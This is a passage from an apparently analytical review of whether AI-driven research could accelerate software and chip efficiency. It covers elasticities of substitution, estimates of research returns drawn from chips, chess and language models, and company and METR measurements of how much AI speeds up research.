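| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means each advance makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

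The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, which makes it hard to learn how companies trade experiments against staff. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

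The first estimate is more reliable but still fragile. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and companies may have bought more compute because they wanted larger models, regardless of what researchers cost. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute another way, σ falls to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, although it is on the other side of the threshold. A σ of 0.89 would still limit progress very little for a long time, because with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

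### How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks

People are also a scarce input as long as AI can't do every task. Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks left to people limit the speed-up to (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), which rises with the automated share f. At σ = 0.5, this limit quadruples each time the share left to people halves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper that hyperbolic growth is therefore possible even when σ is below 1, if the unautomated share shrinks fast enough.

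If AI can never do some research tasks, the ceiling on the speed-up eventually stops rising, but it can still be very high. If people always keep 5% of the tasks, research could become up to 72 times as fast at σ = 0.3, or 400 times as fast at σ = 0.5. After that, research effort would grow only as fast as the human workforce or its productivity, and diminishing returns would slow progress, so the speed-up would be temporary.

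Jones and Tonetti reach the same long-run result for the whole economy. If machines never take over some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples, such as running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia through the night, have no obvious counterpart in AI software research. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American business generally. If the entire economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only because machines eventually take over every task. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that economic growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

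These simulations use one automation process for research and ordinary production alike, so they can't show what happens if AI takes over software research decades before it takes over care work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at software research alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of a unit of compute on those tasks. Each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human share of tasks by μ% and raises efficiency by η%. The returns to the two kinds of progress are

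efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When cumulative research effort doubles, the AI workforce doubles r_E times and the ceiling set by human tasks doubles r_C times. Progress keeps accelerating only if both r_E and r_C are above 1, because the smaller one eventually determines the pace. If only efficiency improves quickly, a growing AI workforce can't make up for the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves quickly, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

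Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year. Both rates are continuously compounded, and the result is 1.07.

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI model completes half the time. The estimate is

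r_C = (k × s × growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. The share of that growth that comes from software is s, which Tadepalli puts at 46%. k measures how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At the estimated value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are about 3.45.

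| | Estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns (r_E) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns (r_C) | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the input ranges come from noisy and mismatched data. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it is in 80% of the simulations. This means that, relative to what each condition requires, AI is taking over tasks faster than it is getting cheaper to run.

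The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explodes, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If software efficiency for running AI grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate for training, r_E would be about 2.1 instead of 1.07.

The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli estimates k from 96 tasks in METR's test set, which have written success criteria. Real research also includes choosing a question and deciding whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, and AI may not automate these tasks in order of length. The formula also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon will indefinitely remove the same fraction of the remaining human work. If AI never takes over a few per cent of the work, the human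 share stops shrinking and r_C eventually falls to zero.

The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is the compute needed to train new models and run experiments. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the 49% applies only if experiments never run short of compute. Adding experiment compute with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill use would cut the efficiency returns to about a third, well below 1. On the other hand, AI never automates research completely in the model, and better-than-human judgment about which ideas to pursue counts only as an efficiency gain on that task. A company with such an AI might progress faster than the model predicts.

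### The same limits in chip research

No comparable estimate of σ seems to exist for chip research. The nearest evidence is Benjamin Jones's value of about 0.5 for the median field. Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3 for the computer industry, but they study how it makes computers rather than how it does research. The 2023 model's limit of about 100 times for chip research was a guess.

Scarce inputs could limit AI software research more tightly than chip research, even though chip research needs physical equipment. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up software design enormously, because nearly all of that work is thinking, and to help much less in fields that depend on experiments. But AI software research depends on experiments too. If compute makes up two-thirds of its inputs, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1.5 times at σ = 0.5 and 2.25 times at σ = 0.67. Forethought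 puts the share of inputs other than human labour in chip research at 40%. If those inputs stayed fixed, the ceilings would be higher, at 2.5 and 6.3 times.

This comparison assumes that σ is the same in both fields, which nobody has checked. It also leaves out Davidson's argument that software progress can reduce the compute needed for the next software experiment. A better chip does much less to reduce the cost of making the next test chip in a factory.

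Even if the ceilings on the two speed-ups were equal, they would affect growth differently. Suppose unlimited AI labour suddenly makes research four times as fast in both fields, while the supply of compute and equipment stays fixed. The table below starts from today's growth rates (sixfold a year for software and 49% a year for chips) and uses the diminishing returns from Davidson and colleagues' 2026 paper, with β = 1 for software and 0.2 for chips.

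| Time since the speed-up | Software efficiency doubles every | FLOP per dollar of new chip designs doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 4.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 0 | 1.2 months | 5 months |
| 1 year | 9.5 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 8.5 months |
| 5 years | 3.6 years | 1.1 years |

Software progress slows to today's pace after about five months and keeps slowing. Software improves only about eightfold in the first year, compared with sixfold a year now. Chip progress is still faster than today after five years, because in these estimates new ideas become harder to find much more slowly for chips than for software. A limit on research speed can therefore keep the gain in software small while allowing a large gain in hardware.

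In reality, companies would keep buying chips. If AI labour were unlimited, software research effort would eventually grow as fast as the compute available for experiments, and software efficiency would grow r times as fast. If r were 1 and experiment compute grew 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate for raw computing capacity, software efficiency would eventually grow 2.6-fold a year too. Software efficiency growth could keep accelerating only if compute growth accelerated too, through better chips or more spending.

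### An experiment that could measure the software bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials. To measure σ well, a trial should vary both AI labour and compute by a lot. Under the equal-weights formula, ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 2.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, a difference few trials could detect. But with a thousand times as much labour per unit of compute, the speed-ups are 32 and 10. A company could create that ratio cheaply by giving some teams ten times the usual AI labour and a hundredth of the usual compute.

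The researchers would then have to test the teams' best ideas at increasing scales. If ideas from the teams with little compute worked as well in large training runs as ideas from the other teams, near-frontier experiments would matter less and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be more believable. If those ideas stopped working at large scale, their second estimate would be more believable.

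Only a few companies could run the last step, because testing an idea at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will fully settle the question. A trial lasting a few weeks might also be too short for the AI researchers to find ways of working that need less compute, so it could overstate how tight the bottleneck would be after a year.

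## How quickly research gets harder in chips and in AI software

All four views rely on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They mostly use values of about 4 or 5 for chips, and between 1 and 1.9 for AI software before adjusting for scarce compute. These values are based on little evidence: one long record of chip research, detailed data on one chess program, and average growth rates for a few other kinds of software.

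### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law. The best-known form of the law is that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. This is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, and actual growth stayed close to that rate for nearly half a century.

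Research effort here means spending on research divided by the wages of highly skilled workers at the time, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The OECD points out that this isn't a headcount, because companies also spend research money on equipment and materials. By this measure, doubling the density of chips in 2014 took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

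Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort. Since density kept growing at the same rate while effort rose, research productivity must have fallen as fast as effort grew, by about 6.8% a year. Dividing the two growth rates gives

r = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5

With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), β is 1/r, or about 0.2. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since density doubled about 22 times between 1971 and 2014 while yearly research effort doubled just over four times.

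Chips are exceptional in this respect. In the same work, research productivity for crop seeds fell about 5% a year, almost as fast as for chips, but crop yields do not double every two years. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about 0.3.

The value of 5 for r depends on how one measures research effort. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the rise in effort at 75-fold, or 10% a year, instead of 18-fold. Both versions used the same history of transistor density, so the change presumably came from the measure of effort. At that rate, r would be 3.5.

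Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom et al.'s main finding depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. The rise occurs because chipmakers were adding transistors more than a million times faster by 2014. This is a good reason to be careful with the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it matters much less for r, which compares doublings of density with doublings of effort and doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

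A more serious problem is that two smooth curves contain little information about cause and effect. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, looked at Bloom and colleagues' data on American productivity, where research effort and productivity rise almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 66 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. A statistical test couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other cases, including chips.

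Chip density and research effort both grew at steady rates, so the historical record can't show how much a sudden increase in research would have sped up progress. For example, r would still be 5 if λ were 0.4 instead of 1 and β were 0.08. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would then speed up progress by about 32%, rather than the 100% expected if λ were 1.

### From transistor density to FLOP per dollar

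FLOP per dollar depends not only on transistor density but also on what a finished chip costs, how fast its transistors switch and how much of the chip does useful arithmetic. Doubling density therefore doesn't necessarily halve the cost of computation, and a better chip design can lower that cost with the same transistors.

Transistor density and FLOP per dollar have nevertheless grown at similar rates. Doubling every two years means density grows 41% a year with annual compounding, while Epoch AI's series for FLOP per dollar range from 26% to 49%. If chip research effort grew 6.8% a year throughout, the Epoch series would imply an r between 3.4 and 5.9. Density is therefore an acceptable stand-in for FLOP per dollar over the long run, though it could be wrong by a third.

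It is harder to tell whether recent progress still fits an r of 5. The 49% growth of 2023 to 2025 shows no slowdown, but Bloom and colleagues' data on research effort end in 2014, before AI drew large sums into chip design. The recent growth implies an r of 5 if effort has been rising about 8% a year, but only about 2.5 if it has been rising 16% a year.

Some of the recent gain also came from moving work from general circuits to specialised ones called tensor cores. Chip designers can make that move only once, so this gain is weak evidence of how hard the next doubling will be. FLOP per dollar is also an imperfect measure of research progress, because it falls when Nvidia raises its profit margin, even if its engineers have found just as many improvements.

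### How Forethought gets from 5 to 4

Forethought changes the historical value in three steps to describe a world where AI does the thinking in chip research.

| What r includes | Value | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs to past chip research | 5 | Historical data |
| Human thought alone | 3 | An assumed 60% share of inputs |
| The greater capability of AI trained on better chips | 6 | Judgement |
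| Further depletion of easy ideas | 4 | Judgement |

The first reduction is needed because Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort covers everything that research money buys, but AI labour replaces only the thinking. Multiplying by 0.6 is correct if the other inputs stay fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 1. If AI labour can't easily make up for a shortage of laboratories and test equipment, the effective r will keep falling as AI labour grows.

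Doubling r for greater capability affects the estimate more than any other step. Without it, the other steps would give an r of 2. The reasoning for the doubling is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a more capable AI adds to chip research.

Forethought makes the last reduction because it expects r itself to fall as chips approach physical limits, so that each doubling of research will yield fewer doublings of efficiency than in the past. The reduction therefore doesn't double count the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which r already allows for.

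### A chess program and four other fields

For software, the best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record what each update achieves. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in playing strength into savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared platform, where developers test whether a proposed change improves the program's play.

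Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, they got an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so their estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

The two methods disagree by a factor of three because dividing growth rates works well only once growth is steady. According to the fitted equation, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The observed 55% was well above that long-run rate, but dividing growth rates assumes that pace could last. Chips are less prone to this error because their growth stayed near 35% for decades.

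Other fields of software don't have comparable records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing papers in each field. They began with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 38 and used a statistical model to narrow the range to values that fit the average.

| Field | Years | Efficiency doubles every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
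|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Solving the logic puzzles means determining whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. The programs for both tasks are ordinary software, so it isn't clear how much we can learn about neural networks from their histories.

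All four central estimates are above 1, but in three of the four fields the interval includes values below 1. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the equation and the count of authors were correct. With only one data point per field, it isn't possible to test whether the equation fits.

The efficiency measures also differ. The computer vision figure is based on the cost of training, and the reinforcement learning figure is based on how much practice a system needs. But in the simplest model of AI doing its own research, the relevant efficiency is the cost of running AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. It concludes that software progress may be able to accelerate by itself, but that the evidence isn't strong.

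Modelers have to pick one number from these estimates. *GATE* uses 1.25 as the returns to software research, citing Erdil and colleagues, and lets the underlying β vary over about a factor of ten. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use 1. Both choices are reasonable and lie in the middle of a range that extends well below and well above the threshold.

### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using counts of published papers as research effort, they found a central estimate higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval above 1. They don't put much trust in this estimate because a count of language papers leaves out both the computing power researchers used and ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections (shortcuts between a network's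 layers), which researchers first developed for images.

Their other estimate uses data from OpenAI since late 2022. They assume that software progress has been steady and divide its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort:

r = (growth of software efficiency) / (γ × growth of compute + (1 − γ) × growth of staff)

Here γ is the share of research money that goes to compute, estimated at about two-thirds. With continuously compounded growth rates of 1.1 a year for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, the formula gives 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

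Counting compute as a research input makes a large difference. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3, and software would appear able to accelerate on its own. But some of the past progress that seems due to researchers may be due to the growing number of experiments they could run. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the longer history, in which hardware and software improved together and better hardware may have let researchers test ideas they couldn't have tested before.

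The estimate is even more sensitive to the rate of software progress. A growth rate of 1.1 a year means that efficiency triples annually. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate from benchmarks, the same formula gives an r of about 1.6, and at tenfold it gives 2. Uncertainty about how fast software has been improving is therefore large enough to leave open whether r is above 1.

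Errors in measuring effort push r in both directions:

- A narrow count of researchers usually grows faster than a broad one in a young field because it starts from a lower base. This is why leaving out academics makes r too low.
- Newly hired researchers may be less productive than those already in the field. If so, effective effort has grown more slowly than headcounts or spending, and the true r is higher.
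- Leaving out an input that has been growing, such as experiment compute or spending on data, makes r too high.

Erdil and colleagues consider these problems largely unsolvable with current methods. More elaborate statistics can't help much if the numbers for effort measure the wrong thing.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The measured rate of progress also depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

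They began with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much more computation the older version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the changes cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and a few techniques they hadn't tested brought the total gain to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

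Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. It was about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated these gains:

| Source of improvement | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352-fold |
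| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two sources account for 88% of the improvement, measured in doublings. This estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the trend would greatly change the total, and LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent as long tuning them. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that progress was much faster at the frontier than at small scale. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, they find a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

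The same research doubled software efficiency 4.3 times at small scale and 11.7 times at the frontier, so r depends on the scale at which efficiency is measured. If r was 1.4 when measured at the frontier, it was only about 0.5 at small scale. The growth of training runs would account for the difference.

Whether software efficiency appears to grow at all can depend on the choice of baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this halves the computation that an ordinary Transformer needs, at any scale. If a company trained ever-larger models of this kind without inventing anything new, its software efficiency would seem to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

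A software intelligence explosion would happen on a fixed stock of chips, so past progress that relied on growing training runs is a poor guide to it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = min(software efficiency, training compute) × training compute

In this formula, better software helps until efficiency equals training compute, and after that only more compute helps. An AI that did all the software research would soon run out of useful improvements.

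But they also suggest why the past may be too pessimistic a guide. Companies had growing budgets, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of smaller training runs, as some academic groups already do. If such methods are about as easy to find, progress could still be rapid on fixed compute, even though past progress depended on scale. This is untested because nobody has run a large research programme with top researchers and a fixed compute budget.

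### Gains that come from data

Better training data raises measured software efficiency, as a better algorithm does. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they note that most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, while the creators of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain.

If much of companies' progress comes from paying experts to write problems and grade answers, then counts of AI researchers leave out an important input, and r is lower than it appears. This work might also be harder to automate than programming. But AI systems can filter text, check answers and build practice environments for other models. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering existing text gives a one-time boost, while the supply of data for later stages of training can keep growing and may be easier to automate.

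Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate progress due to algorithms from progress due to data, for instance by training models with old algorithms on new data and with new algorithms on old data. These experiments would be much cheaper than testing compute bottlenecks, but small training runs would again miss any gains that appear only at scale.

### Measuring spending inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues propose replacing paper counts with the companies' own accounts. They would calculate the growth of research effort as a weighted average of the growth in human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI on research tasks, with each input weighted by its share of research spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most for its money will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. Even if the company makes mistakes, the shares reflect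 what it believes about each input.

The returns to research are then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of this combined effort. Like the simple division for chess, this method works only when growth is roughly steady. The same number could be calculated from total research spending, adjusted for changes in input prices, but no suitable price index exists yet because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't.

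Most of the necessary data are missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, along with efficiency gains at several scales;
- research staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers;
- spending on experiments and on running AI for research, over time.

One proposed low-cost substitute for randomised trials is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

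For now, they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. That assumption lies behind their 15% threshold for the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares with a current estimate of 9%. The required gain is 1 / (6.5 × r), where 6.5 describes how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. If research effort still triples every year, other rates of software progress give these results:

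| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At sixfold growth, the required gain is about the same as the current estimate, so the software loop would already be close to sustaining itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% is very likely too high, because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster and progress hasn't, r is lower than in the table.

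This proposal measures the strength of the whole loop as it operates, including any difference between AI and human researchers. A historical r can't do that because it describes research done by people. If the companies published these numbers every few months, outsiders could see whether the loop was approaching the point of sustained acceleration, even if nobody agreed on the right equation.

### Which conclusions hold up

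The estimate of r for chips could be much too high and the true value would still be above 1. The 2017 draft's faster growth in effort gives an r of 3.5. Counting only human thought lowers it to 2.1, and Forethought's allowance for harder ideas then lowers it to 1.4. Also using the slowest of Epoch AI's price-performance series, at 26% a year, brings it below 1, to about 0.9. Returns above 1 are therefore likely, unless physical limits are closer than Forethought assumes or equipment becomes a tight bottleneck.

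The claim that r is five times as high for chips as for software is less certain, because the two numbers come from different methods. Using the same method for each field, dividing growth rates, gives 5 for chips, 2.4 for chess, 1.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 for computer vision, so returns for chips are two to three and a half times as high as for the other fields. A smaller gap would weaken the case that automating a task in chip research has an unusually large effect, though chips would still rank higher.

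For AI software, the estimates don't clearly rule out any value of r between about 0.5 and 2, so they don't justify confidence either way about whether software progress can accelerate by itself on fixed compute. The equation is another source of doubt for both chips and software. Chip research effort grew 18-fold over four decades, whereas full automation could increase research labour by a factor of thousands within a few years. In the basic equation with λ = 1, that increase would immediately make progress thousands of times faster, even though researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

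There is much less uncertainty about how quickly a one-time boost to research fades. With λ = 1 and a constant level of research effort, the growth rate of efficiency halves after r/g years, where g is its initial growth rate with continuous compounding. Software efficiency growing sixfold a year has a g of 1.8, so its growth would halve after about 7 months if r is 1 and 13 months if r is 2. FLOP per dollar has a g of 0.4, so its growth would halve after 5 years if r is 2 and more than 12 years if r is 5. Even if r were the same in both fields, the gain would last over four times as long in chips, because efficiency doubles far less often there at today's pace.

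## What AI already does for software efficiency

Nearly all the estimates of r come from years when people did the research. It is harder to establish how much AI now adds, because AI companies mostly publish figures about code and working time, while the models require a figure for how much faster software efficiency grows. An outside assessment of Anthropic from autumn 2026 comes closest to measuring the whole effect. It found that the company's AI models were improving about twice as fast as before and credited most of the increase to AI, though other explanations could account for a large part of it.

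### From lines of code to effective compute

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on a task, the speed-up of a laboratory's research, and the growth of software efficiency (effective compute per FLOP). AI can write a large share of the code even when software efficiency grows slowly.

Suppose an experiment used to take a researcher five hours of coding and five hours of other work, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results. AI now writes 90% of the code. The researcher still has to explain what the code should do and check it, so coding goes three times as fast, not ten times. The experiment takes 6.7 hours instead of 10, and each researcher completes 1.5 times as many experiments.

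Experiments also need chips. In Greenblatt's formula from the first section, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With 1.5 times the labour and the same research compute, progress is 1.25 times as fast.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Speed of coding | 3 times |
| Output per researcher | 1.5 times |
| Pace of the laboratory's research | 1.25 times |
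| Growth of software efficiency | From 6-fold to about 9-fold a year |

The last row assumes that all the research aims at efficiency, although some would go into products and safety. Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.5 times as fast as before. If checking AI's code took as long as writing it, AI could write 90% of the code without speeding anything up.

### What AI companies report about their own work

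Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed company figures. In May 2026, Claude, the company's AI, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

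Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for research. The calculation in METR (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that σ is 1. Output per researcher then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This is much higher than the 1.5 in the example above, partly because researchers can now switch to methods that need more code and less of everything else when code becomes easier to produce. The result doesn't depend much on σ. At σ = 0.5, the same assumptions give about 2.7, and Kwa finds a gain of more than twofold in every version of the calculation.

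Kwa's result depends much more on whether the extra code is worth as much as the old code. If half of it adds nothing, the gain falls from 2.83 to 2, and if three-quarters of it adds nothing, the gain falls to 1.4. A reader of the note objected that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more product ideas, but the share that turn out to be good doesn't rise. Anthropic's own examples support this objection. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors in the company's service. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so without AI nobody would have done it. Such work is useful to customers, but it raises the line count without making training more efficient. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

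If the 2.83 figure is right, Davidson's 2023 formulas imply that AI does between 29% and 65% of research tasks, depending on how fast it does them. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same figure would mean progress is about 1.8 times as fast with research compute fixed.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions.

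OpenAI has published less that is relevant to efficiency. The share of its research compute going to AI coding has risen 100-fold, which measures how much its researchers use AI but not how much they gain from it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes a December 2025 post in which OpenAI called recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

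### Time saved on a task

Trials are better evidence than surveys because they compare similar work done with and without AI. In METR's best-known trial, from early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result is now well out of date. METR (2026) believes that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026, but it had trouble measuring the gain. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

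METR (2026) asked people to estimate how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median speed-up was threefold, but the median increase in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the question. This gap may arise because, when AI makes work faster, people also take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents estimated that the gain in value rose from 1.3-fold in March 2025 to twofold in March 2026.

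A newer trial doesn't rely on self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script (code that gives a trained model a short round of further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast.

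This is a large difference between two models released within a year of each other, and the task is real efficiency research on a small scale. But the trial was a pilot with one task, and METR had set the goal and scoring in advance. The 1.8 is also measured against an older AI, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

### Efficiency gains that AI has found

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the clearest early case of AI improving the training of leading models. It uses a language model to write many variations of a program, runs and scores them, and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code, which multiplies large grids of numbers, by 23%. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which suggests that this piece had accounted for only about a twentieth of the total.

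If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, it improves by 1% about every two days. AlphaEvolve's saving was worth a lot of money to Google but was a tiny part of a year's progress at that rate.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a smaller problem. The company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks.

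| Who optimised the code | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times |
| A skilled person, in 4 to 8 hours | 4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52 times |

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from performing slightly worse than a skilled person given about half a day to performing far better.

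Real training code has much less waste to remove. Chips usually run at 20% to 70% of their peak speed in training (see the first section). Code that does the same arithmetic with less waiting can therefore speed up a run at most fivefold if the chips start at 20% of peak, and 1.4-fold if they start at 70%. Larger gains have to come from reducing the amount of arithmetic, through better network designs, data or training methods.

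There is less evidence that AI can find such methods by itself. METR found in autumn 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions could come soon.

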